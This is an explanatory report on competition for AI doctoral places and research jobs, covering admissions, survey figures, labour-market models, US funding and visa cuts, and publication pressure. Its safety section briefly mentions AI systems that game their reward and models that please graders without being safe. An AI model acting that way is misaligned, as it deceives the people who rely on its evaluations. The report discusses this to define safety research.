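# Competition for AI researchers and PhD places, and its effects on AI safety

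## How people become AI researchers

AI researchers design, train and study artificial intelligence systems at universities, companies, government institutes and non-profits. They usually enter the field through a doctorate (PhD) in computing, a research degree that takes about six years in the United States and is supervised by a professor, known as the student's adviser. People in the field use the term "talent pipeline" for the courses, degrees, fellowships and first jobs through which a student becomes a researcher.

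Far more people apply for doctoral places than departments can admit, and companies outbid universities and one another for those who finish. Frontier companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable AI models, are among the most eager bidders. A California law, available as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a "large" one as a frontier developer that also took in more than $500 million in the previous year. In everyday use, "frontier" is a looser term for whichever companies currently lead.

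### From a first project to a first job

A computing student at an American university typically starts in research by joining a professor's project, either at their own university or on a paid summer programme elsewhere. The professors choose the students and can't take many. The National Science Foundation (NSF) has paid for about 2,700 undergraduates a year to do computing research since 2019, according to *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025), a study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. In 2023, some 52,000 students declared a computing major at doctorate-granting universities alone. One summer programme at Carnegie Mellon University had 52 places that year and received more than 778 applications.

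Students who have done a research project are twice as likely to apply for a computing PhD as those who haven't, and more likely to be admitted. Some of that gap must exist because students already drawn to research seek out these projects. But a project also gives students a recommendation letter from a professor who has watched them do research, which coursework can't provide.

In December of her final year, a student applying for a PhD sends grades, a statement of purpose and letters of recommendation to several departments. She hears back in late January or February and has until 15 April to choose. *Getting a Computer Science PhD in the USA*, a guide by a professor who has read thousands of applications, explains that professors decide in practice whom to admit, although the graduate school formally admits them. In many departments, each professor picks students for their own laboratory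 while a committee monitors standards and funding. In others, the committee makes every choice.

At the University of Washington, both individual professors and a committee help choose PhD students. Current PhD students and postdocs (researchers on short contracts after the doctorate) screen the applications first. Professors in about fifteen research areas then read the remaining applications and interview a short list, and the committee makes the final decision. According to the National Academies, applicants reach the committee only if at least one professor is willing to argue for them.

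To get a PhD place, an able applicant also needs a professor who works on the right subject, has funding, and wants another student that year. A very good applicant can be rejected because any one of these is missing, and will rarely learn which. The odds are also poor. In 2025, 125 North American departments told the Computing Research Association that they had received about 47,000 applications, and 141 reported making about 6,000 offers, though one person may have submitted many of those applications.

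Once admitted, the student takes courses and exams for a year or two and then mostly does research. Her adviser has the most say over her progress. In the summer she may work at a company as a research intern. The company's researchers choose the interns, usually after interviews, and her adviser has to accept her absence for a few months. An internship lets the student and the company assess each other before they discuss a permanent job.

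Who decides on that job depends on where she applies:

- At a university, the professors of the department choose, leaning heavily on letters from outside experts. Many graduates spend some time as a postdoc first, and there a single professor usually does the hiring.
- At a frontier company, the research team and its managers choose.
- At a government institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, officials choose, within public pay limits and often subject to a security clearance.
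- At a non-profit, such as METR, which measures what AI models can do, the organisation's leaders choose, within what their donors will fund.

According to the National Academies, 56 percent of new US computing PhDs go into industry and 38 percent into academia, where more than half of them are postdocs. Government laboratories and non-profits together get about 3 percent. These figures cover all of computing, and AI graduates are more likely to enter industry than graduates in fields such as theory. Returning to academia is hard, because people in companies often can't publish or teach enough to compete for a senior academic post.

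Frontier companies also hire engineers, mathematicians and physicists who never did a computing PhD. But the guide, written in 2021, says its author knew only a small number of people doing industrial research without a doctorate, and treats them as exceptions that almost confirm that industrial researchers usually have one.

### Who pays, and why supervisors limit the places

US computing departments normally waive PhD students' tuition and pay them a stipend, which was about $30,000 for the academic year according to a 2022 guide. Some students earn the stipend by running classes and grading as teaching assistants. A few hold fellowships, which give them the most freedom to choose a research subject. The National Science Foundation's main fellowship programme made 207 awards in computing nationwide in 2025.

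Most PhD students live on research assistantships. The adviser wins a grant, usually from a federal agency, and uses it to pay the student to work on the funded project. The Departments of Energy and Defense may ask for demonstrations, visits and quarterly reports, while NSF tends to allow more freedom. In either case, the grant partly determines what the student studies.

*Getting a Computer Science PhD in the USA* explains that professors considering an applicant have in mind the cost of a student, roughly $300,000 over five years. That is $60,000 a year, about twice the stipend; tuition and the university's overheads account for much of the difference. A professor who admits a student is promising to raise that sum, often before having all of it. When grants look uncertain, universities admit fewer students. The Association of American Universities, which represents leading research universities,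 reports that many universities have grown warier of long commitments to new doctoral students in science and engineering for this reason.

Even with enough funding, PhD places would be limited because a doctorate is an apprenticeship, and one professor can train only so many students at once. A field's supervision capacity is the number of students its senior researchers can train well at one time. Group sizes in computing range from one or two students to more than ten, according to *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025). If a professor has six students and each stays six years, one place opens each year on average. A department with forty such professors can therefore admit about forty students a year, even if applications double.

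The National Academies also conclude from national figures that PhD programmes have plenty of qualified applicants and would admit more if they had the funding and faculty. A student with her own fellowship needs little funding from her adviser but just as much of the adviser's time. Applicants concentrate on the famous departments, however, and some of the others may well have room.

### Admissions in Britain and the rest of Europe

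An American student can go straight from a four-year bachelor's degree into a PhD with no fixed end date. In many other countries a student needs a master's degree first, and the doctorate has a set length.

In Germany, the Netherlands and the Nordic countries, a doctoral student is often an employee. She applies for an advertised post on a particular project, and the professor who holds the grant hires her. In Britain she may apply to a named supervisor with a proposal, or to a centre for doctoral training, which admits a group of students each year. British funding usually lasts three to four years and may be decided separately from admission, so an applicant may be offered a place but no funding.

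European applicants commit to a subject sooner than American students, who have a year or two of courses in which to change their minds. Many US departments, though, also want to see a clear area of interest before they admit anyone. In all these systems, a senior researcher has to agree at some point to supervise the student.

### Why conference papers count

Selectors at every later stage look at a candidate's papers, and in AI that means conference papers. The most prominent general machine learning conferences are NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Authors submit a complete paper by a deadline, other researchers review it, and the organisers accept or reject it a few months later. Amato and colleagues describe such conferences as computing's primary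 place of publication, equal to or better than journals, and often with acceptance rates below 20 percent. In most sciences, by contrast, researchers present work at conferences and formally publish it later.

*Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure*, a 1999 memo from the Computing Research Association, gives the classic reasons for publishing at conferences rather than in journals. A conference paper took about seven months to appear, while a journal article took one to two years. Conference papers also got four or five reviews, compared with two or three at a journal, and their authors had to present the work to their peers. The drawbacks were a page limit and little time for polish.

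Speed explains less of the conferences' importance than it used to, because AI researchers now post most papers online before peer review. But conferences still provide a judgment from outsiders, on a known date, that a busy professor or hiring manager can take in quickly. Selectors therefore treat an accepted paper as a signal of ability. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown* (2025) reports that NeurIPS grew from 412 papers in 2014 to 2,674 in 2022, and ICLR from 198 in 2017 to 2,261 in 2024.

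### Safety research and capabilities research

Capabilities research aims to make AI systems able to do more, for example by developing a training method that lets a model solve harder programming problems. AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes alignment (getting systems to pursue the goals that people intend), evaluation, monitoring and related policy. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* listed such problems as harmful side effects and systems that game their reward. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits that paper with turning philosophical worries into a technical agenda.

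Anomaly detection, which means getting a model to detect inputs unlike anything in its training data, is one of the clearest examples of safety research. It helps operators catch failures and attacks, and *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) shows that researchers can improve it without making the model much more capable in general.

To succeed, a capabilities researcher has to show that a system can do something, while an alignment researcher has to show that nobody can make it do something. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that in alignment research, the 0.1 percent of cases in which a system failed may then be more informative than the 99.9 percent in which it passed.

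A lot of work is harder to classify as either safety or capabilities research. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the ones they prefer. Some of the method's developers wanted a first step toward systems that do what people intend, but the method also made chatbots more useful, and so easier to sell.

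In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave each of 26 chat models a single capabilities score based on its results on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning, then measured how closely that score tracked the models' results on safety tests. The correlations were 79 and 62 percent for two common tests of alignment with human preferences. Capabilities tests correlate with one another at about 68 percent on average, so these alignment tests behaved much like capabilities tests.

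That is good evidence about the tests but weaker evidence about the research, because both tests record which answers people or automated graders like, and a model can please its graders without being safe. A project on human feedback could prevent real harm that neither test would detect. Ren and colleagues want to reserve the term "safety research" for work whose goals can be measured separately from general capability. That standard is sensible for benchmarks, but evidence about careers can almost never meet it, because job titles and surveys record what people are trying to do. The definitions here are therefore based on purpose, although the effects of research can differ from its purpose.

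Safety fellowships are a shorter way into this work. These programmes, of which MATS is the main example, pair newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers for several months. Mentors often choose their own fellows, much as professors choose doctoral students.

### Who enters, what they work on, and whether they ask

Who enters AI research, what they work on, and whether they deliberate are separate questions that are easily confused. To deliberate here means to consider whether to do a piece of work at all, as distinct from how to do it. The same people would study different things if the grants changed, and a researcher can spend a whole career on safety without once asking whether a particular project was worth doing.

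Selection effects make the confusion worse. A selection effect is a change in a group caused by who enters or leaves it, rather than by anyone in it changing. For example, a field might have 100 researchers, 40 of whom doubt that some of its work should go ahead. Over a year, 10 of the doubters and 2 of the others leave, and employers fill the 12 vacancies with 2 doubters and 10 people without doubts. The field still has 100 people, but only 32 of them have doubts. Surveys at the start and end of the year would show doubt falling by eight percentage points, even though none of the 88 people who stayed had changed their minds. Someone reading the surveys could easily conclude, wrongly, that researchers had talked themselves out of their worries or been talked out of them by their employers.

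The share of people with doubts can fall even if nobody leaves. If 40 of the original 100 people have doubts and another 100 join, 20 of them with doubts, the share drops from 40 percent to 30 percent.

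## Overheated admissions: applications, places and delayed supply

Doctoral admissions are overheated when applications grow much faster than places, so that the credentials needed to get in keep rising. A department that has rejected 95% of applicants for a decade is very selective, but it isn't overheated if an applicant who would have got in ten years ago would still get in today. Departments count applications and entrants every year, so it is easy to check whether applications are growing faster than places, but credentials, such as published papers, are harder to track.

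### Applications and places since 2022

The fullest figures come from the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, an annual count of students, staff and graduates in American and Canadian computing departments. In the fixed group of 63 departments used to track trends, international PhD applications rose 88 percent between 2022 and 2025, from 15,469 to 29,071. Domestic applications rose 44 percent, from 4,444 to 6,419, and total applications rose 78 percent.

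The number of places did not keep up with applications. New computer science PhD students in the fixed group peaked at 1,714 in 2021, dipped, recovered, and then fell 15 percent to 1,446 in 2025. In a wider Computing Research Association comparison of 119 departments that reported in both 2024 and 2025, the number of new doctoral students in all computing fields fell 13 percent, from 3,419 to 2,982. Judged by applications and entrants, computing was clearly overheated by 2025.

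The new-student figures are for autumn 2025, and most applicants for that intake would have applied in December 2024. So the surge in applications largely came before the Trump administration changed research funding and visa policy, and the drop in entrants came after.

The totals for every department that replied in 2025, not just the fixed group, give a rough idea of the odds:

| | Applications | Offers | New students |
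|---|---|---|---|
| Departments reporting | 125 | 141 | 141 |
| Total | 47,267 | 5,955 | 3,140 |
| International share | 77% | 71% | 69% |
| Women's share | 24% | 26% | 25% |

The shares of women, and the international share of new students, leave out people whose details the departments didn't know. In total, there were about eight applications per offer and fifteen per new student, and 53 percent of offers led to a student enrolling. The application ratios make admission look a little easier than it was, because sixteen fewer departments reported applications than offers. The average department had 378 applications, 42 offers and 22 new students, or nine applications per offer and seventeen per new student.

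Departments made offers on about 16 percent of domestic applications and 12 percent of international ones. International students may each apply to more departments, which would lower their success rate per application even if they were just as likely to get a place. The gap therefore doesn't necessarily show that professors prefer domestic applicants of equal merit. Women were only a quarter of applicants, though departments didn't know the applicant's sex for 14 percent of applications. Selection barely changed the balance between men and women.

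The number of departments varies between tables because the association invited 226 and 141 replied, often with different staff filling in different parts of the form. Replies have fallen from 179 in 2020, so raw totals could show a decline even if no department had shrunk. The association therefore uses a fixed group of departments for trends, though this group is skewed towards large research departments, which tend to report more reliably. In that group, total computer science PhD enrolment rose 5 percent in 2025, to a record 10,056. Across the 123 departments that reported in both 2024 and 2025, total doctoral enrolment in computing fell by 2 percent.

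### How many people, and how many in AI

An applicant's real chance of a place depends on how many departments each person applies to. With fifteen applications per new student, one applicant in fifteen would get in if everyone applied to a single department, and about two in three would get in somewhere if everyone applied to ten. The true figure is probably between these, but application totals aren't enough to work it out, or to tell how much of the growth since 2022 came from new applicants and how much from nervous ones applying more widely. When people hear that the odds are worse, they may apply to more departments, which makes every department's odds look worse still.

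Computing is also only a proxy for AI. The survey includes students of databases, networks and theory, and it misses AI students in statistics or electrical engineering departments. AI and machine learning are the largest specialties among new computing PhDs, so AI must account for a good part of the crowding, but its exact share is unclear. Suppose a third of the fixed group's applications in 2022 were for AI. Applications for AI then rose 78 percent by 2025 if they grew at the same rate as the rest, or more than tripled if they accounted for all the growth.

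ELLIS (2026), a European network of AI researchers that runs a joint PhD programme, received completed applications from 2,111 people in its latest round, 43 percent more than the year before. It admitted 121, or one in seventeen. Everyone applies through one portal, so the total is close to a count of people rather than applications, although many of them surely applied elsewhere too. Some 231 advisers had signed up to take students, so ELLIS admitted about one student for every two advisers. Each student needs two advisers, in different European countries.

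The ELLIS figures suggest that AI places are hard to get even when each applicant is counted only once. They can't show that AI is more competitive than other fields of computing, because there is no comparable count of individual applicants for those fields.

### The cobweb model

Labour economists have a standard explanation for why applications surge like this and what happens when the extra students graduate. Freeman (1976) worked it out for engineering in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers*. Students choose a field based on current pay, but they don't reach the job market until years later, when pay may have changed a great deal.

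The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) uses the founding of NASA in 1958 to illustrate the effects of delayed supply. Demand for engineers jumped, but training new ones took years, so employers competed for existing engineers and pay rose sharply. Employers complained of a shortage. High pay drew more students into engineering, and they graduated about four years later. Pay then fell, people talked of a glut, and enrolment dropped, which led to the next shortage. A graph of pay against the number of engineers spirals inwards like a spider's web.

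In its simplest form the model has two equations:

w(t) = a − b × L(t)

L(t + k) = s × w(t)

Here w is pay, L is the number of researchers, and k is the number of years it takes to train one. The strength of demand is represented by a, b is how much pay falls for each extra researcher, and s is the number of people willing to do the job per unit of pay. The top equation gives what employers will pay today. In the bottom equation, the workforce k years from now depends on today's pay, and this delay causes the problem.

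An invented example shows the size of the swings. Pay is in thousands of dollars, b = 0.1, s = 5 and training takes six years. The market starts in equilibrium with a = 300 and 1,000 researchers earning $200,000 each. Then a boom raises a to 450.

| | Researchers | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Before the boom | 1,000 | $200,000 |
| Boom begins | 1,000 | $350,000 |
| 6 years later | 1,750 | $275,000 |
| 12 years later | 1,375 | $312,500 |
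| 18 years later | 1,563 | $293,750 |

The new equilibrium is 1,500 researchers paid $300,000 each. Pay first jumps past that to $350,000, because the workforce can't grow for six years. The students who enrolled because of the higher pay graduate when it has fallen to $275,000, which attracts too few students to the next cohort. Each swing is half the size of the one before, because b × s = 0.5. If b × s were 1, the swings would stay the same size, and above 1 they would grow.

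Immigration dampens the cycle, because employers can hire trained people from abroad within about a year. The National Academy of Engineering credits the 1990 expansion of skilled-worker visas with making engineering's cycles shorter and milder.

### Students who look ahead

In this account, students expect today's pay to last, even though they have seen booms before and can see how many others are enrolling. Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, built a model in which students try to forecast demand, and it fitted American data on engineers reasonably well. Enrolment in their data responded strongly to career prospects, as Freeman would expect, but students seemed to consider future prospects as well as current pay.

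QuantEcon's *Rosen Schooling Model*, an economics lecture, sets out their model in four parts, which simplify to this:

- Pay: w(t) = d(t) − α × N(t), where d is demand, N is the number of researchers and α is the drop in pay for each extra one.
- Workforce: N(t + k) = δ × N(t + k − 1) + n(t), where δ is the share of researchers who stay each year and n is the number of students who enter.
- Value of entering: v(t) is all the pay a student expects after graduating, with later pay counting for less.
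- Entry: n(t) = s × v(t).

The important change is in v, which now depends on w from graduation onwards, rather than on w today as in the cobweb model. A large class already in training will push that future pay down, which discourages new students. The National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment*, which discusses an earlier version of the model, concludes that a market of such students should fluctuate less than one in the cobweb model.

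Students who look ahead should respond less to a pay boom when they face a six-year PhD than when they face a four-year degree, because more of the rise will have faded by the time they finish. Suppose only 80 percent of the rise survives each year, and students discount the future at 5 percent a year. The rise is then worth 34 percent of its current value after four years of training, and 20 percent after six.

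Engineers may be a poor guide to PhD students, though, because most engineers need only a bachelor's degree. Forecasting pay several years into a research career is much harder, and *Neglected Margins of Adjustment* points out that students may overrate their own chances of a breakthrough or a permanent post. Grants also create a need for students now, whatever the job market will be like when those students graduate, so research funding can fill PhD places that employers' demand wouldn't justify.

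The 78 percent rise in computing applications could have happened whether or not students look ahead. They may have reacted only to current salaries, or they may have reasonably forecast that AI would keep growing. A weak job market for new bachelor's and master's graduates could also have made six more years at university seem better than looking for work.

### When supervisors limit the places

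Both models assume that anyone who wants to train can do so, but supervision capacity limits the number of computing PhD students. In the invented example, suppose supervisors can train only enough people for a workforce of 1,200. Pay then settles at $330,000. At that pay, 1,650 people would like to be researchers, so 450 of them miss out. The result is a permanent queue for training and high pay for researchers, without a glut or a crash.

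This seems closer to what has happened in computing than the full cobweb model. High pay quickly increases applications, but the number of graduates changes much more slowly. The National Academies describe steady growth in computing doctorates over the past two decades, largely in step with demand from companies and research universities. The number of doctorates would probably have swung more if students had been free to enrol at will.

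Supervision capacity can grow, however, if professors enlarge their groups or universities hire more professors before companies hire them. In the year to 2025 it shrank. According to the Computing Research Association, its fixed group of departments lost 6.6 percent of its assistant professors and 5.4 percent of its full professors, and 90 percent of responding departments lost at least one faculty member. Departments hope to hire more assistant professors next year, but a new professor takes several years to produce a first PhD graduate.

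### The deep learning boom

Kyunghyun Cho, a machine learning professor at New York University, saw one of these cycles firsthand. He wrote *i sensed anxiety and frustration at NeurIPS’24* (Cho, 2024) just after the conference, where many students close to finishing their PhDs were worried about jobs.

In Cho's account, the boom began with a shortage of people trained in neural networks. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, started to beat older methods at recognising speech around 2010, and by 2014 large companies were convinced that a major change was coming. Only a handful of laboratories had been working on neural networks, and undergraduate courses barely covered them. Companies competed for those laboratories' graduates and professors, offering two to five times academic pay and the freedom to choose a research topic and publish. Universities then struggled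 to hire people to teach the subject, which held back the supply of new researchers while demand rose sharply.

Students noticed and applied for PhDs in large numbers, but Cho says the number of available advisers limited how many could start. That limit loosened by about 2016, when many professors had switched to deep learning and were expanding their groups fast.

Up to this point, events fit a cobweb model in which limited supervision held back supply for a few years. In that model, pay then falls because too many people graduate, whereas Cho thinks companies began to want a different kind of work. They had hired researchers to prepare for a future technology, and large language models turned that technology into a product. Products need steady, standardised engineering, which PhD programmes don't teach, and companies with a route to revenue are less willing to let researchers choose what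 they work on. Universities had meanwhile begun teaching the practical skills to bachelor's and master's students, who could do much of this engineering. Some PhD students had spent five years preparing for a kind of job that was disappearing.

Cho offers this as a stream of thoughts, based on conversations at one conference and on his own students. The employment figures fit his account well for 2024 but rather badly for 2025. The Computing Research Association reports that, among new US computing PhDs from the fixed group of departments whose jobs were known, the share going into industry fell from 63.1 percent in 2022 to 54.8 percent in 2024. It rebounded to 61.4 percent in 2025, even though those departments produced a record number of doctorates. Across all responding departments, only 11 of the 1,515 graduates with a known outcome were unemployed.

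Departments didn't know what had happened to another 578 graduates, more than a quarter of the total, and people without a job may be less likely to tell their old department. The survey also counts an industry research post with complete freedom the same as a post maintaining a chatbot, which matters because Cho's complaint was mainly about the kind of job on offer. The rebound makes a collapse in demand for computing PhDs very unlikely, but it doesn't show that the old research jobs came back.

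One graduate's experience in 2026 is closer to Cho's description. In *job diary*, Liu (2026) called the search for work on language models or alignment "super challenging" and had learned how much engineering skill the research requires. A single diary can't show how common this experience is.

Rembert reports in *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* that graduate computing enrolment fell 27.1 percent in the two years to autumn 2026, as companies cut entry-level coding jobs. Master's students, who make up most graduate enrolment, account for most of the drop. Visa problems also explain part of it, so the whole drop can't be attributed to students reacting to news about jobs.

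### Funding cuts and visa rules

Until 2025, PhD places depended mainly on student demand and the supply of professors. Since then, the US government has mattered at least as much.

The number of students starting a full-time doctorate in science, engineering or health fell 9.9 percent in 2025, according to *First-Time, Full-Time Enrollment in Master’s and Doctoral Programs Declined in Science, Engineering* (2026), from the National Science Foundation's statistics office (NCSES). The number of new students on temporary visas fell 16.2 percent, from 23,756 to 19,915, and the number of new students who were citizens or permanent residents fell 4.4 percent, according to an analysis in the Chinese press by 周 (2026), *美国博士新生骤降10%，特朗普动摇美国人才根基？*. The number on temporary visas is still above its 2017 level, after several years of fast growth. The number of citizens and permanent residents, about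 26,300, is the lowest since at least 2017.

The squeeze on doctoral admissions continued in 2026. *New PhD Admissions Data Show Threat to U.S. STEM Workforce, Breakthroughs, Innovations* (Miller and Smith, 2026) gives the Association of American Universities' figures for 55 leading research universities, which admitted 15 percent fewer doctoral students across all subjects for autumn 2026 than a year earlier. International applications fell 21 percent, while domestic applications rose 3 percent.

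Miller and Smith mainly blame unreliable federal funding. Agencies have cancelled grants, slowed down new ones and sent proposals to political appointees for review. Some universities now let a department admit a student only if it already has the funding. Others have used their own money to support current students who lost their grants, which leaves fewer places for new students. The association lobbies for research funding, so it has an interest in this explanation, but the rise in domestic applications supports it. A loss of student interest would not explain why universities turned away more domestic applicants.

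Much of the damage came from the threat of cuts. The administration proposed to reduce the National Science Foundation's budget by 54.7 percent for 2027, as 周 notes, but the 2026 budget fell by only 0.9 percent. Because a PhD lasts several years, professors have to worry about both proposed and enacted budgets. Some cuts did take effect. MIT reported a 20 percent drop in federal funding and an equivalent reduction in graduate admissions, according to The World's *International student enrollment at US colleges falls 3%* (2026). Diario Libre's *Universidades de EE. UU. registran merma del 15 % en admisiones* (2026) reports that Caltech planned to admit 40 percent fewer new graduate students.

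In 2026 the US government finalised a rule that replaces international students' permission to stay for their whole degree with a fixed four-year term, which is shorter than most American PhDs. The Council of Graduate Schools' *Status of International Graduate Students in the United States* (2026) reports that 78 percent of surveyed institutions expected the rule to reduce international applications. A judge has temporarily blocked the rule, according to Boston 25 News' *Fewer students are traveling from abroad to study at US universities*.

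The government has also proposed charging universities for each graduate who stays to work under Optional Practical Training, which lets science and engineering graduates work for up to three years on a student visa. Boston 25 News puts the fee at $70,000 per student, and Higher Ed Dive's *International student enrollment fell 2.7% in 2025-26* at up to $100,000. Many foreign PhD students rely on this scheme to move into jobs at American companies, so a high fee would make the PhD itself less attractive.

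Most of this does not show in the totals. Higher Ed Dive reports that international doctoral enrolment rose 3.1 percent in 2025–26, to 158,152. According to Yeni Şafak's *New international student enrollment in US falls 15% this fall* (2026), active doctoral visas were up 6 percent in October 2026. The totals include everyone who started in the past six years or so, and intake was strong in the years before 2025. Students whose degrees have been delayed by cancelled grants also stay in the count longer.

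Some commentators see no harm in having fewer PhD students. In The College Fix's *Ph.D. admissions fell 15% over past year as international applications drop*, Chance Layton of the National Association of Scholars, a conservative academic group, argues that the labour market hasn't yet absorbed the surplus graduates of earlier years. That may be true of some subjects, but it seems unlikely in computing, where very few of the graduates with known outcomes are out of work.

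Computing admissions may still be overheated in 2026, but this is less certain. More than three quarters of computing's applications come from abroad. If international and domestic applications in computing changed as they did across all subjects at the 55 universities, total computing applications would have fallen by roughly 15 percent. Admissions fell by the same amount, so on this rough estimate the crowding has stopped getting worse but has not eased. Domestic applicants would be worse off, because slightly more domestic applications would be competing for fewer places.

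Employers won't feel the smaller intakes for some time. The record number of computing doctorates in 2025 came from the large classes that started early in the decade, and the Computing Research Association expects the number to fall in the early 2030s. In a cobweb cycle, students respond to pay, but too late. These cuts, however, were unrelated to employers' demand for AI researchers, and universities can't quickly reverse their effect because a student turned away in 2026 would have graduated in about 2032.

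## What competition for places selects for

Admissions become excessively competitive when the credentials applicants need rise along with the number of applications. In AI, expectations seem to have risen most for published papers.

### From sign of promise to expectation

Tim Dettmers, who won PhD places at Stanford and four other universities, described "publication inflation" in 2018. As more students applied to study machine learning, more of them had papers, so a single paper did less to set an applicant apart. Students had once got in without any papers, but Dettmers thought that was often no longer possible.

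Dettmers also listed the kinds of applicant that one leading programme admitted, all of whom had at least one paper. Those from the top two undergraduate universities had one to three papers, while those from outside the top twenty had at least four, unless they had attended the best university in their country. Dettmers treats the percentage given for each kind as a chance of admission, but the seven percentages add up to 99, so they are more likely to be shares of the admitted students. If so, about 73 percent of those students came from top-twenty undergraduate universities.

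In *Getting a Computer Science PhD in the USA*, Brown University professor Shriram Krishnamurthi writes that by 2021, AI-related fields were "absolutely flooded" with applicants, and professors in those fields were applying the admissions standards of more prestigious universities. Research experience also counts for more at more competitive departments. But he reassures readers that most undergraduates won't have a meaningful paper. Professors want to know whether an applicant led the work or just wrote some scripts. Applicants without a paper can show ability in other ways, such as rebuilding and testing a published algorithm.

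The two accounts are compatible if papers became normal first in AI at the most famous departments and remained a bonus elsewhere. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from only one successful applicant and one professor, neither of whom compared the records of admitted students across several years. Researchers have counted papers in biology, though for a later career stage. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) cites a study of evolutionary biologists at the French research agency CNRS, where new recruits had 12.5 papers on average in 2005 and 22 in 2013.

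### The rat race

In 1976 the economist George Akerlof described a "rat race" in which employees work faster than they would like, because employers take speed as a sign of ability. Applicants who write papers to win a PhD place can end up in the same position.

Suppose Ana and Ben are equally able and want the same place, which is worth 10 to each. Each can spend a year writing an extra paper, which reduces their payoff by 3. The professor picks whoever has more papers and tosses a coin if they are tied. In the table, Ana's average payoff comes first and Ben's second.

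| | Ben writes no extra paper | Ben writes one |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana writes no extra paper** | 5, 5 | 0, 7 |
| **Ana writes one** | 7, 0 | 2, 2 |

Ana does better by writing a paper whether Ben writes nothing (7 rather than 5) or writes one too (2 rather than 0). The same is true for Ben, so both write papers and end up with 2 each when they could have had 5. There is still only one place, and the professor knows no more than before about which of them is better.

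The extra paper has benefits that the example leaves out. A student learns a lot by writing a paper, and the paper may contain something useful. If the abler applicant can also write one more easily, papers help the professor choose. Nobody has measured how much of the real competition is waste and how much is training or useful sorting.

The result also changes if the year costs one applicant more than the other. Suppose Ben's family needs his wages, so the paper costs him 6. Ana will write one anyway. Ben then gets −1 on average if he writes a paper and 0 if he doesn't, so he doesn't write one and Ana takes the place. The professor sees that only Ana has a paper and may easily conclude that she is more talented.

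### How rigour can fall without cheating

Smaldino and McElreath built a simulation to find out what happens to the quality of research when output wins positions. It has 100 laboratories, which test hypotheses of which only one in ten is true. Each laboratory has a level of effort, e, from 1 to 100, which stands for the care it takes to avoid false results. More careful work is slower, so the chance that a laboratory starts a new study in a given round is

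h = 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(e)

A laboratory's power, W, is its chance of getting a positive result when the hypothesis is true. When the hypothesis is false, the chance of a positive result is

α = W / (1 + (1 − W) × e)

Journals publish every new positive result and no new negative ones. With power fixed at 0.8, these formulas give the following averages for 100 rounds:

| Effort | Studies | True findings published | False findings published | Share false |
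|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62.5 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 36% |
| 15 | 76.5 | 6.1 | 13.8 | 69% |
| 1 | 100 | 8.0 | 60.0 | 88% |

The laboratory with an effort of 15 publishes two and a half times as many papers as the one with 75. It also publishes slightly more true findings, but a reader cannot tell them from the false ones.

After each round of the simulation, an old laboratory closes and a new one opens. The simulation draws ten laboratories at random, and the new laboratory copies, with small random changes, the methods of the one with the most credit for its publications. This represents successful professors whose students start their own groups. Over a million rounds, average effort fell and the share of false findings rose. The decline was a selection effect, which happened because careful laboratories had fewer successors and not because any simulated scientist cheated or decided to be less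 careful.

Smaldino and McElreath then let laboratories repeat one another's studies, and made the original laboratory lose 100 times the credit for a new finding if a replication failed. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort still fell to its minimum, only more slowly. With enough replication, careful laboratories can do better on average, but a few careless ones are lucky enough never to get caught. Those few have the highest output, so they supply most of the successors.

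A simulation can show that this mechanism works in principle, but not that it explains any real field. Smaldino and McElreath's real-world evidence comes from 44 reviews of research in the social and behavioural sciences between 1960 and 2011. On average, the studies had a 24 percent chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve over the period, despite repeated complaints from statisticians. Researchers who knowingly chose low-effort studies would have produced the same pattern, and Smaldino and McElreath expect that both explanations are partly right. They also point out that many hiring committees try to judge quality, which the simulation leaves out.

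If the model applies to machine learning, a group that compares its new method with a badly tuned rival method will find publishable improvements faster than a group that tunes both, and its students will learn to do the same. But machine learning has some protection that the simulated laboratories lack, because other researchers often want to use a published method and will notice if it doesn't work.

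### Rushed work in structural biology

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, measured how competition affects research in structural biology. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive records how well each structure fits the experimental data, so Hill and Stein could measure quality without relying on anyone's opinion of the work.

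They took 20,434 newly solved structures and predicted how many citations each would attract, using only facts that the scientists knew beforehand, such as the organism and the number of earlier papers on the protein. Then they compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th. The more promising structures were 60 percent more likely to involve a race between teams, though only about one in ten did. Teams finished them more than two months sooner, but the structures' quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower, enough to move a typical structure from the middle of the field to roughly the bottom quarter.

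Adjusting for protein size, in case promising proteins are simply harder to solve, reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth. Hill and Stein also looked at publicly funded groups whose job was to cover as wide a variety of proteins as possible, and who published only about 20 percent of their structures in journals. The quality of these groups' structures fell much less as the proteins became more promising. From the difference, Hill and Stein attribute 0.4 standard deviations of the quality gap to competition, which they consider a cautious estimate.

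The same lead scientist did worse work on more promising proteins, so careless scientists crowding into popular topics can't explain the result either. Here the same people cut corners under pressure, whereas in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation research gets worse because of which laboratories survive.

Other teams later recovered most of the lost quality, but they usually had to start again with a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate the cost at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

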